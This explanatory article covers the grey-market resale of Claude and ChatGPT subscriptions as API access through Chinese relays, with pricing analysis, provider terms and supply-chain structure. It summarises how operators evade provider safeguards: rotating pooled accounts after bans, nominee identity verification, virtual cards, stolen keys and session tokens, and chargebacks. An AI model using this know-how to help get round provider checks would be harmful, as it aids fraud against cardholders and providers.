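# Reselling Subsidised AI Subscriptions as API Access, and the Identity Checks Meant to Stop It

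## How access to frontier models is sold and restricted

The resale of AI subscriptions is a grey-market trade in access to frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The companies that build these models, among them Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), sell individuals monthly plans at a flat price and charge programmers and businesses by usage. A flat-price plan can provide far more use than the same money buys at the metered rate, so resellers pool many plans and sell the capacity, often to people in countries the companies do not serve. The companies have responded with tighter usage limits, account bans and, in Anthropic's case since April 2026, identity document checks.

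In a typical purchase, a software developer in China wants to use Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing programs. Anthropic does not serve China, and signing up directly would take a foreign phone number, a foreign bank card and a virtual private network (VPN) to disguise the developer's location. The developer instead changes the server address in the tool so that it sends requests to a reseller, and pays the reseller in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The reseller's server forwards each request to Anthropic through an account that somebody else opened and returns the answer, so the developer never has an Anthropic account. This kind of server is called a relay, or a transfer station (中转站) among Chinese developers. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) puts the usual price at one yuan for each dollar of use at Anthropic's list prices.

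### Tokens, subscriptions and API access

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. The text a user sends is counted as input tokens, and the text the model writes as output tokens.

Software uses a model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider normally bills for this access per token. The provider's limits are mostly on speed. In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic raised the limit on its Opus models from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens a minute for API customers on its lowest tier, according to Shrivastava, in *Anthropic hikes Claude usage limits for paid users post SpaceX compute deal*.

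A subscription, by contrast, has a fixed price and a cap on usage. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists Max at $100 a month for five times the allowance of the cheaper Pro plan. A larger plan, Ultra, has ten times Pro's weekly allowance. Anthropic's plan table gives these allowances as multiples of one another, not in tokens, so outsiders have to measure how many tokens a plan provides.

Claude plans have two usage limits that apply at the same time. Anthropic tells subscribers that a session limit starts with the first message and resets in full five hours later, while a weekly limit resets at a fixed time assigned to each account. Chat, Claude Code and the desktop app all draw on the same allowance. Anthropic added the weekly limit on 28 August 2025 to restrain subscribers who ran Claude Code around the clock, shared accounts or resold access, according to Tech.co's *New Rate Limit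 Introduced For Anthropic’s Claude*. A week holds 33 full five-hour sessions. Someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, will use perhaps ten of them, whereas a reseller with customers in several time zones could use nearly all of them, and a session limit alone would do little to stop that.

Google's plans are structured similarly. In *Google AI Ultra changed limits?*, a thread started by artificialdata on Google's developer forum, a subscriber asked why a limit had suddenly appeared. The reply described a baseline quota for premium models and credits, similar to purchasable ones, included in the plan.

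A Claude subscriber who reaches the usage limit can wait for it to reset or continue at standard API rates. The subscriber may therefore pay very different prices for the same model before and after reaching the limit, and the resale trade depends on that difference.

### Why coding agents use so much

Flat pricing works tolerably well for chat, because people type slowly and stop to read, but much less well for coding agents. A coding agent lets the model carry out a task by itself over many steps, such as opening and editing files, running tests, reading the error messages and trying again. Each step is a separate request, and the software must resend the earlier conversation every time because the model keeps no memory between requests.

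To take an invented but plausible example of how fast this adds up, suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 more. Over 50 steps, the model reads 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 tokens of starting material and 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,450,000 tokens of accumulated history, for a total of 2.95 million. In a chat of ten exchanges at 500 tokens each, the model re-reads only 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 22,500 tokens, plus the new questions. The agent, which can run unattended, uses more than a hundred times as many tokens as the chat.

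Providers reduce this effect by caching, or storing, the repeated text so that re-reading it costs much less. The saving lapses after a long break, and Anthropic warns that the next message in a project then counts the stored material in full again. Connected tools and higher "effort" settings, which make the model reason for longer, increase consumption further.

In May 2026 Anthropic tried to remove this sort of use from its flat-rate plans. Heavy use through third-party agent tools had upset the pricing, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*, and from 15 June subscribers were to pay for software-driven use from a separate monthly credit, at full API rates. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June. In October it added monthly API credits to its larger plans, but a program signed in with a subscription still draws on the subscription's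 own limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). If subscriptions worked only through a chat window, a relay would struggle to pass customers' software requests through them. But a subscriber's own software may legitimately do much of what a relay needs done, and the difference is that a relay does it for customers.

### What the providers' terms forbid

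Anthropic and OpenAI both tie an account to one person. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid subscribers to share login details or make their account "available to anyone else". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also forbid making an account "available to anyone else". OpenAI lets one person use several devices but asks a second person to open a separate account, citing security, the risk of misuse and the tailoring of the service to an individual. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* adds that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", so an account that serves many strangers breaks this condition even if it stays within its limits.

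Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms both prohibit resale outright. Anthropic's subscribers may not "resell the Services" or help anyone else do so. OpenAI's subscribers may not "lease, sell or distribute" its services, and a separate clause forbids them to "circumvent any rate limits or restrictions", which seems to cover rotating through a pool of accounts.

The rules for API customers are less restrictive. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a business use Claude "to power products and services" for its own customers, so a company can build a legal-research tool on Claude and charge for it. The same terms forbid customers to resell the service itself "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, a business customer may not "resell or lease access to its Account".

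Whether a reseller is legitimate therefore depends largely on the provider's approval. OpenRouter, an American company that offers many providers' models through one interface, also forwards customers' requests. Qian acknowledges that a transfer station looks functionally identical, but says that legitimate aggregators have contracts with the providers and charge standard rates. A transfer station has no such contract, and its customers have no one to hold accountable for what happens to their requests in transit.

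### Regional limits

Both companies also restrict where people may use their models. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the permitted places and omits China, Hong Kong and Russia, among others. OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded places. A warning above the list of supported places says that OpenAI may block or suspend an account for "accessing or offering access" from elsewhere, which covers sellers as well as users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* applies the same warning to ChatGPT.

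For some time, developers in China could often reach OpenAI's API even though China was not on the company's list of supported places. In June 2024, OpenAI wrote to them that it would begin blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. The block was based on where traffic came from, so it did not stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore from using the API, or a server there from forwarding requests from Shanghai.

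On 5 September 2025 (4 September in the United States), Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban on companies in unsupported regions to any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there, wherever that entity operates. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel Chinese-owned companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if they are based abroad. It also feared that they would use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

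To enforce the new rule, a provider now needs to know who is behind an account. It can infer a user's location from an internet address, a phone prefix or the country of a bank card, though these can be easy to fake. A request to a model contains no similar evidence of ownership, so the provider has to ask and then decide whether to believe the answer.

Businesses use know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to establish who their customers are and to monitor the relationship afterwards. The term comes from banking, where the law requires such checks.

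Anthropic's API customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity. Since April 2026, the company has also asked selected Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. To encourage verification, it exempts Ultra subscribers who verify their accounts from the five-hour limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic enforce their restrictions differently. People in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account going with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method, while Anthropic suspends accounts it suspects of Chinese control, often without warning, according to users (WIRED, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, 2026). This probably helps explain why so much of the relay trade involves Claude.

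### Breach of terms, breach of law, and fraud

Much of this trade may be no more than a breach of contract, though writing about it often treats every resold account as a crime. A subscriber who lets a reseller use the idle half of a plan has broken Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic can close the account, but that alone does not make the subscriber a criminal. The position of a developer in China who buys access through a relay is less clear, because the developer never signed up with the provider. OpenAI's terms treat use of its services as agreement to them, but it is not obvious that this would bind a relay's customer who never saw them.

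Whether anyone has broken a law depends on the country and the people involved. The providers' regional policies are company rules, and they exclude more places than American law requires. Both companies cover sanctions and export controls in separate clauses. OpenAI forbids use in or for the benefit of "any U.S. embargoed country or territory", and Anthropic bars its API customers from giving access to anyone under US sanctions. China as a whole is under no such embargo, but particular Chinese companies are under sanctions or export restrictions, and a relay operator who does not check customers' identities cannot tell when the relay is serving one. The law can also change quickly. WIRED reported that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model worldwide a few days after release, in response to export controls from the Trump administration. Fable models have since returned to Anthropic's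 paid plans.

Chinese law also requires anyone who offers an AI service to the public in China to file it with the authorities and pass a security assessment, according to Qian, and most transfer stations have done neither. Small ones usually escape punishment, but the risk rises with size. The government has shown little interest in keeping its own developers away from American models.

Fraud is deception for gain, and this trade has several kinds of victim. Some of the relays' accounts are paid for with stolen or fraudulent credit cards, so they cost the operator almost nothing and a cardholder or bank bears the loss. Qian could not establish how large that share is. Anyone who submits a forged identity document deceives the provider. A relay that charges for Claude Opus but secretly sends requests to a cheaper model defrauds its own customer, who has no contract with Anthropic and is unlikely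 to be able to prove the substitution.

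## What a flat-rate subscription is worth at API prices

A relay can undercut Anthropic's list price without a stolen card or a forged document, by paying for an ordinary subscription and using it to its limit. Analysts compare a plan with metered access by calculating its API-equivalent value, which is what the tokens used under the plan would have cost at the provider's published API prices. A subscriber who pays $200 and uses tokens that would have cost $1,000 has received five times the plan's price in API-equivalent value. The same plan may be worth $50 to one person and thousands of dollars to another, so any figure for a plan's value is only meaningful for a given level of use.

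### The SemiAnalysis test

In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid tier from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long, agent-style coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly cap, and priced the tokens at standard API rates, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. The $200 ChatGPT Pro plan provided about $14,000 of usage a month, or 70 times its price. The $200 Claude plan, then called Max 20x and since renamed Ultra, provided about $8,000, or 40 times its price. A subscriber who reaches the cap therefore pays about 1.4 cents on ChatGPT, or 2.5 cents on Claude, for each dollar of usage at API rates.

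Earlier guesses were much lower. By the old rule of thumb, a $200 plan was worth at most about $2,000. The blogger Quinn repeats a community estimate of $5,000 to $6,000 for the Claude plan, with a ratio of 10 to 30 depending on the task and the model. A later summary of SemiAnalysis's work in the newsletter Fireside Alpha gives about $12,000 for OpenAI's plan and the same $8,000 for Anthropic's.

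Caching, which discounts re-read text, could account for much of this spread. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, a rate card that follows API rates, lists cached input at a tenth of the price of fresh input. The hypothetical agent in the previous section read 2.95 million tokens over 50 steps, but only 108,000 of those were new; the other 2,842,000 were repeats. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens through the API, so the agent's input would cost $29.50 without caching and $3.92 with it ($1.08 for the new text and $2.84 for the repeats). Valuing a plan by multiplying all its tokens by the full input price would, for this task, overstate its worth more than sevenfold.

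Even a correctly priced total probably overstates what heavy use costs the provider. Most of that $3.92 is for text the provider has already processed, and retrieving stored results takes far less computation than producing them. If the provider saves more than the 90% discount it passes on, the gap between list value and cost widens each time the agent re-reads its history. Caching also affects how fast a task uses up a plan's allowance, according to OpenAI. SemiAnalysis ran long, uninterrupted coding sessions, which suit caching best.

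The June figures are also out of date. On 20 July Anthropic ended a period of bonus usage, which cut its regular limits by 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. If SemiAnalysis's $8,000 included the bonus, the same plan was worth about $5,300 afterwards. A cut in API prices also lowers a plan's API-equivalent value, even when the subscriber can do as much work as before. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half its predecessor's API price, so a plan that supplied as many Sol tokens as it had of the older model would have lost half its API-equivalent value. It is safer to conclude from the test that a fully used plan was worth tens of times its price than to rely on the exact figures of 70 and 40.

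### Price, cost and the word "subsidy"

Strictly, a provider subsidises a subscriber only when serving that person costs more than the plan brings in. Much of the commentary on these numbers uses "subsidy" more loosely, to mean that heavy subscribers pay far less than API customers do for the same tokens. A plan can be worth 40 times its price at list rates while the provider loses far less than the difference, because the list price includes a profit. Tom's Guide makes the same point, that OpenAI is not losing $14,000 on anyone.

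The provider's actual loss depends on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving the customer. SemiAnalysis estimated the level of use at which each plan stops making money. For OpenAI, it was 11.4% of the allowance on the cheaper plans and 5.7% on the most expensive; for Anthropic, it was about 20% and 10%. On the two $200 plans, 5.7% of OpenAI's $14,000 allowance and 10% of Anthropic's $8,000 allowance both come to about $800 of use at list prices. If the plans break even at that point, serving $800 of use costs $200, a quarter of the list price, which implies that SemiAnalysis assumed a gross margin of 75%.

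No public accounts confirm that margin. Anthropic's filing to go public is confidential, and SemiAnalysis acknowledges that it therefore has to estimate the company's finances. In May, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) estimated for SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on running its models had risen from 38% to 70%, according to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026). The firm's estimate for Anthropic's API business alone is above 85%, according to Fireside Alpha. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) cites reported margins of 33–40% for OpenAI and Anthropic, but these are blended across each company's business, so loss-making subscribers would pull them below the margin on API sales. OpenAI forecast that its margin would reach 52–67% within five years. MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* openly scorns this forecast because competitors will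 influence OpenAI's prices.

The table below applies four of these margins to the June maximums.

| Assumed margin on API prices | Cost of serving a fully used $200 Claude plan | Break-even use, Claude | Cost of serving a fully used $200 ChatGPT plan | Break-even use, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | $4,960 | 4.0% | $8,680 | 2.3% |
| 70% | $2,400 | 8.3% | $4,200 | 4.8% |
| 75% | $2,000 | 10.0% | $3,500 | 5.7% |
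| 85% | $1,200 | 16.7% | $2,100 | 9.5% |

A fully used plan loses money in every row. Breaking even would require a margin of 97.5% at Anthropic and 98.6% at OpenAI. OpenAI gives 70 times the price only to the few subscribers who reach the limit, and a seller with an ordinary margin can afford a generous limit if hardly anyone reaches it. The limit is therefore not proof that margins are close to the break-even figures, although CodeSOTA argues that they must be because no business would otherwise give away 70 times its price. The analyst Evans (2026) makes the much weaker and more plausible claim that running the models clearly has a positive gross margin.

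Sceptical estimates need the same care. dshr (2026), a blogger who doubts the industry's finances, says estimates usually range from $8 to $14 of cost per dollar of revenue, but acknowledges that the SemiAnalysis test does not reveal the real cost of a token. At a 75% margin, a fully used Claude plan costs $10 per dollar of revenue and a fully used ChatGPT plan $17.50. Costs that high are believable for an account at its limit, but if they were typical, they would be very hard to reconcile with even the lowest reported company-wide margin.

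### Light users, heavy users and account pools

A flat price works because most people use much less than they are allowed. For example, 100 subscribers to the $200 Claude plan bring in $20,000 a month, and assuming the 75% margin, a fully used account costs $2,000 to serve. If 5 subscribers use their full allowance and the other 95 use 5% of theirs, the heavy users cost 5 × $2,000 = $10,000 and the light users cost 95 × $100 = $9,500. Average use is 9.75%, and the plan makes $500. Each light user pays $200 for service that costs $100, and the difference covers the loss on the heavy users.

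Providers have other reasons to accept this. Cheap plans build habits, win market share while the competition is still open, and let a company charge different customers different prices. Quinn observes that large firms tend to avoid consumer plans and pay API rates because they want stronger guarantees about their data, while independent and open-source developers benefit from the cheap plans. According to figures reported by Fireside Alpha, API sales make up more than 80% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. If the API margin is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate, profits from business customers could cover the losses on many subscribers.

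Neither company has published its subscribers' average use, which would settle whether the plans pay for themselves. Tom's Guide reports only that the typical subscriber stays well below the thresholds. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, one honest heavy user, the programmer and blogger Willison, puts his own use at about $1,000 a month per provider at API prices, or 12.5% of the Claude maximum and about 7% of the ChatGPT one. On SemiAnalysis's cost assumption, both companies lose slightly on this self-described power user, who costs each about $250 a month to serve on a $200 plan.

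The operator of an account pool can fill the hours that a single subscriber leaves idle, and has a strong incentive to, because unused allowance expires. Usage of each pooled account therefore moves towards the maximum. If pooled accounts replace 5 of the 95 light users in the example, 10 accounts now cost $20,000 to serve and the other 90 cost $9,000. The plan goes from a profit of $500 to a loss of $9,000, with the same number of subscribers and the same revenue.

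Pooling also lets a company that would otherwise have paid API rates buy consumer-plan capacity through a relay, so the provider loses a full-price sale and still pays to serve the tokens. It is unclear how many relay customers would have paid the list price, particularly where the provider does not sell to them.

A weekly cap limits the damage from each account, but resellers still have the same incentive to reach it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026), Anthropic keeps the five-hour limit on newer $200 accounts until their holders complete verification, which it says is meant to prevent fraud and abuse.

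### How the providers changed their plans in 2026

Anthropic tried several times during the year to narrow what a subscription covers. In January it began restricting the use of subscriptions in other companies' tools. On 22 April its pricing page stopped listing Claude Code as part of the $20 Pro plan, which would have raised the tool's minimum price to $100 a month. *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) records the confusion that followed. An Anthropic executive said the company was running a test on about 2% of new sign-ups, and the company restored the page within hours.

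The larger change, a separate credit for programmatic (software-driven) use, was planned for 15 June but never took effect, although articles from May describe it as settled. Anthropic still lets third-party apps draw on the subscription's ordinary limits and does not charge separately for third-party use in general, whatever it did about particular outside tools from January.

In October, Anthropic supplemented its plans with monthly API credits, giving $100 to subscribers on the $100 plan and $200 to those on the $200 plan. Unused credit expires at the end of the billing cycle. According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, subscribers cannot spend the credit in Claude Code or the Claude apps. The $200 credit adds 2.5% to the $8,000 maximum that a reseller could otherwise extract from an account.

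Anthropic did partly meter its most expensive model, Fable. Since July, subscribers to the larger plans have been able to spend at most half their weekly limit on it, and Pro subscribers have had to pay by usage after a one-time $100 credit. The company had intended to remove Fable from the flat-rate plans altogether. According to The Decoder, it probably changed course because of competition from OpenAI, which had released a model with similar performance at a third of the cost.

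On 10 September, OpenAI paused new sign-ups and upgrades for its $200 plan only, after demand for GPT-6 Astra exceeded its computing capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, said the $200 plan put the most strain on its systems. During such a shortage, the API list price is closer to the true cost of a heavy subscriber, because the computing power that person uses could have gone to a customer paying API rates.

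*ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the plan reopened on 30 September with an allowance worth roughly half as much at API prices. GPT-6 Sol users still got about the same number of tokens because Sol's API price had also halved, but Astra users got half as many because Astra's price had not changed. The Chinese news report *OpenAI将重新开放200美元套餐，但Tibo被骂惨了* (华尔街见闻) described an angry reception and linked the cut to the $14,000 estimate.

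OpenAI has since cancelled the reduction. Subscribers who had the lower allowance now get twice as much, the same as everyone else on the $200 plan, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The company also doubled the allowance for its work and coding agents on the $100 plan and on a new $500 plan. So at the end of 2026 OpenAI is increasing its flat-rate allowances, even though it lists reselling as a reason it may restrict an account.

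OpenAI chose to approve some third-party tools. In May, the company behind the code editor Zed announced that ChatGPT subscribers could use their plans inside it. It contrasted this with Anthropic's planned credit and with GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant that was about to move entirely to usage-based billing. Subscribers have to turn on sharing and can limit how much a partner tool uses. This seems a sensible compromise on resale, since honest users keep their choice of software and OpenAI can tell which approved tool a request came from. A relay cannot simply claim to be an approved tool, though it can still send requests through one.

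Google's position is less clear, and the evidence comes from subscribers. In *AI Ultra Plan Quota Limits Killed After Latest Update*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer on its most expensive plan complained of losing 20% of a quota after three small requests to Claude, which the service also offers. The customer had more than 20,000 credits a few days earlier and fewer than 10,000 at the time of writing. The complaint is consistent with Google's plans, which combine a baseline quota with credits, but one user's experience cannot show how the company sets its limits or whether resale affected them.

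### What metering would remove, and what honest users would lose

If providers charged list price for every token, resellers using honestly paid accounts could get no discount larger than the official one for prepaid use. Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* lists $1,000 of prepaid use for $700, a saving of 30%, which could hardly support the present resale trade. By the June figures, a fully used $200 plan saves 97.5%.

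Metering would not end resale. An operator who pays with stolen cards does not care what the tokens cost. Someone in a country that Anthropic does not serve may be willing to pay full price or more for access. And a seller who secretly delivers a cheaper model can advertise any discount. Metering would remove the discounts that depend on the flat price, which are probably what attract people who could have bought access directly.

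Metering only programmatic use, as Anthropic planned to do in June, would affect ordinary subscribers less, but it depends on telling software apart from people. Claude Code makes that distinction hard to draw by design, and a relay's traffic can look much like Claude Code's.

Anthropic could also lower its caps. If it cut the monthly maximum from $8,000 to $2,000 at list prices, Willison's $1,000 of use would still fit. A pool would pay 10 cents per dollar of listed use instead of 2.5, which is still a 90% discount. Removing the discount entirely would take a cap of $200, which would remove it for every other subscriber too. Moderate caps would leave the reseller a margin but raise the number of accounts it needs. At a $2,000 cap, the same supply takes four times as many accounts, each with its own payment method and its own chance of being asked for identification. Caps and identity checks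 therefore work better together than either does alone.

Honest heavy users would pay much more at API prices. Willison would pay each provider about $1,000 a month, where a $200 plan now suffices. He also objects to the uncertainty. He teaches journalists to use coding agents and will not build a course around a tool that might cost them $100 a month, a sum that matters more outside high-salary countries. A flat plan also protects its buyer from mistakes, because an agent stuck in a loop overnight uses up an allowance instead of running up a bill. Businesses on metered access have no such protection. Evans reports surprise at the size of Claude Code bills, and says that Uber had spent its entire budget for 2026 by the middle of the year.

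One compromise would be a smaller flat allowance, with further use charged to the metered credits that both companies already sell. Anthropic lets subscribers cap their monthly spending on these credits (*Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*). Most subscribers would notice little change, and the heaviest would pay more than they do now but would know their maximum bill in advance.

Competition makes it hard for one company to do any of this alone. When Claude Code briefly disappeared from the $20 plan in April, Sottiaux promptly promised that OpenAI's equivalent would stay in its free and $20 plans. Anthropic withdrew the April page, paused the June change and kept Fable in its larger plans, and OpenAI cancelled its September cut. The providers know their flat prices are open to abuse, but they have repeatedly decided that losing honest customers would be worse.

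Sottiaux told subscribers in September that OpenAI would rather keep cutting API prices than hold them high and offer discounts through subscriptions. He predicted that a dollar would eventually buy about the same amount of usage through the API as through a subscription. Even if Anthropic cut its API prices by 75%, which would leave it no gross profit under SemiAnalysis's assumption, an $8,000 allowance would still be worth $2,000, ten times what the subscriber pays.

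## How accounts are pooled and sold as an API

To profit from flat-rate pricing, a reseller has to use accounts meant for one person each to serve many customers who expect an ordinary API. The capacity comes from an account pool, a set of accounts that one operator controls and whose allowances are used as a single supply. A relay passes customers' requests to the provider through those accounts.

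### One request, there and back

Suppose a developer in Shanghai asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent sends the relay its instructions, the conversation so far and some of the developer's code, together with a key that the relay issued. The relay checks the key and the customer's balance, then passes the request to the pool, which picks an account with allowance left and sends the request to the provider under that account's credentials. The request looks to the provider like one from a paying subscriber, so it runs the model, deducts the tokens from the subscriber's allowance and returns the answer by the same route. The relay then charges the customer's balance. The agent edits a file on the developer's machine, runs the test again and sends the next request. The whole task might take fifty requests.

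Each request can go through a different account, even in the middle of a task, because the agent resends the whole conversation every time. Lenhard (2026) writes in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* that a pool can hold dozens or hundreds of accounts and switches between them when the provider flags one. The new account cannot use the text that the provider cached for the old one. According to Qian, relays that rotate accounts often make customers pay full price for context that would otherwise be nearly free.

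*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 relays, explains that a customer's request reaches the relay over one encrypted connection, and the relay decrypts it before sending it onwards over another. The relay's operator can therefore read everything, change the instructions, choose another model or edit the answer, despite the encryption.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
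|---|---|---|
| Customer | The answer, the relay's bill, and the model name and token count that the relay reports | What the relay sent onwards, which account carried it, which model replied |
| Relay operator | The full request and answer, the customer's balance and internet address | The account used, if a separate business runs the pool |
| Pool operator | The full request and answer, the remaining allowance and status of each account | The customer's identity, unless the relay passes it on |
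| Provider | The request as it arrives, the account, its payment details, the address of the last server | The customer's identity and location, any change made on the way, the resale price |

Because the chain includes several businesses, a customer who gets a bad answer cannot tell which of them caused it, and the provider has similar trouble tracing a bad request. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the network-intelligence firm Team Cymru describes the provider as seeing only the relay. The relay hides the customer's identity and location, but the provider still receives the text of the request, which may contain a company's name or comments in Chinese. The provider can link these clues only to the account holder, who may have nothing to do with the resale.

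### The supply chain behind a relay

Qian and Lenhard both describe a chain of specialised businesses. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, drew on informal conversations, desk research and public discussions among Chinese developers. Lenhard encountered the trade as an engineer on an AI gateway that abusers kept attacking, and found a Chinese forum where operators openly discussed their methods. Willison (2026), in a blog post that takes its title from Lenhard's article, identifies one forum thread as the article's principal source. Lenhard also writes for Vectoral, a company that is developing fraud-detection models and so has an interest in the problem looking large. Even so, Lenhard and Qian agree on what each business in the chain does.

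Account merchants, at the top of the supply chain, register accounts in bulk or acquire them from other people. Text-message verification services provide them with foreign phone numbers, and card merchants sell them virtual payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. Qian also describes engineers who study Anthropic's software to find out when its detection methods have changed. When an account must pass an identity check, brokers recruit nominees, real people who verify an account that someone else will use. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* reports that one such broker gets orders for one or two accounts from individuals and for whole batches from pool and relay operators.

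Pool operators combine these accounts and sell the capacity through a single interface. Relays turn that capacity into a retail product, with a Chinese-language website, invoices and customer support on WeChat. Some of their customers are secondary resellers, who buy wholesale and sell to individuals on the shopping site Taobao. Lenhard found that many operators run both the pool and the relay, and that forum members often use the two words interchangeably.

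Team Cymru's findings offer some independent support for Qian and Lenhard's account and show the trades they describe advertising to one another. A free program that many relays run listed 26 commercial sponsors on its public page. Fifteen sold access to AI models through relays, seven sold residential proxies (connections that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes) and two sold accounts. One of the other two ran a delivery network built for relay traffic.

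Retail sellers make little effort to hide. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to Claude (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks receive a combined 3.6 million website visits a month, although not every visit leads to a purchase and one customer may visit many times.

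### Why removing one link does not stop the trade

According to Qian, almost nobody runs the whole chain, which makes it easy to repair. If Anthropic bans an account, the pool sends the next request through another and buys a replacement. If a relay closes, its customers find a new one on a price-comparison site and change the server address in their software, while the pool that supplied it sells to other relays. If an account merchant disappears, the merchant's phone and card suppliers can serve the next one, and they also have customers in other kinds of fraud. Qian says sellers can set up a new relay within hours of a ban.

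Blocking the servers is similarly difficult because they are spread across many hosting companies. Over eight days of scanning, Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays, a count that later passed 80,000. They were on 457 networks, and no hosting company held more than about 11% of them. If a provider persuaded the largest host to remove every relay, about nine in ten would still be running. One business can run several relays, so the count does not show how many resellers there are.

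Although the market survives, individual customers may lose service. Relays that buy from the same pool will fail together when the provider finds it, and each replacement account costs money. Some sellers of stolen access promise a free new login if the provider blocks the first, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article. A seller who gives that guarantee expects bans and has included the cost of replacements in the price. Bans can therefore raise resale prices without ending resale. On underground forums that Google monitors, the average price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, a Japanese report on Google's findings. The report attributes the rise to attackers' growing need for capable models, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of enforcement.

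### The software has lawful uses

A gateway is a program that puts many accounts or providers behind one interface. An ordinary company may use one to keep its own API keys in one place, give each team a budget and track who spent what. Lenhard found that almost every relay he examined ran on one of two free gateways, one-api and its offshoot new-api, and he calls both neutral, legitimate tools. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial APIs used in academic research, traced 11 of 17 services mainly to the same two programs.

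In Team Cymru's scan, by contrast, 9,456 of the first 10,867 relays (87%) ran a newer program that converts subscriptions into API access, and most of the rest ran its predecessor. The two findings may not conflict, because Lenhard started from relays that advertise to the public, whereas a network scan finds relays running software that the searchers know how to recognise and may miss others.

The newer program is harder to call neutral because it includes billing for individual users and has relay operators among its sponsors. But a developer could still run it privately, and Qian reports that some Chinese developers have built their own relays so that no operator can read their work. A ban on gateway software would mostly burden companies that manage their own keys. Whether a relay is illegitimate depends on which credentials its operator loads into it and who can use it.

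### Where the cheap tokens come from

Among the sources of supply, only the divided subscription depends on the flat price. In the simplest version, the operator pays for a $200 plan and splits it among several customers, each with an hourly token quota. A variant uses the idle part of someone else's plan. Either way, the supply renews every week as long as the account stays active.

The other sources would exist even if every subscription disappeared.

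Qian mentions the $5 free trial credit that Anthropic gave new API accounts. Operators automate registration, use up the credit on each account and register more. It takes 1,600 such accounts to match the $8,000 of monthly use that SemiAnalysis measured on one $200 Claude plan.

Cloud companies that resell Claude and other models give new customers credit worth far more than $5, and startups can apply for tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth.

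**Education and corporate discounts.** A reseller buys access at a discount meant for students or a particular company and sells it at a higher price. Qian lists this among the relatively innocent methods, and neither investigation includes a figure for it.

**Payment fraud.** An operator may pay with a stolen card, or pay with a legitimate card, use the tokens, and then ask the bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback). Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* describes a third method, in which the operator opens an account that bills after use and makes sure the card no longer works when the bill arrives.

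Some operators use API keys and logins stolen from real customers, who then get the bill. Malware can copy both API keys and session tokens, the small files that keep a browser logged in. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a leaked collection from 5,871 infected machines that contained thousands of session tokens still valid for technology and AI services, and dozens of working API keys.

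**Other companies' products.** Pools also hold accounts for coding tools built on frontier models, and some operators send their traffic through poorly protected customer-support chatbots. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that appeared to offer free use of a model, set up to see who looks for unprotected servers. They received 426,832 requests in four weeks. Most of the traffic only checked what was available, and only about 6% of the addresses asked a model to write anything.

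No source measures how much of the relays' supply comes from each of these. Lenhard says his June article was about stolen keys and bulk-registered accounts, so it cannot show how common divided subscriptions are. Team Cymru's scan suggests they are common, given what the software on most of the scanned relays does. But that software can use stolen logins as well as paid ones, and the scan does not show how many tokens came from each.

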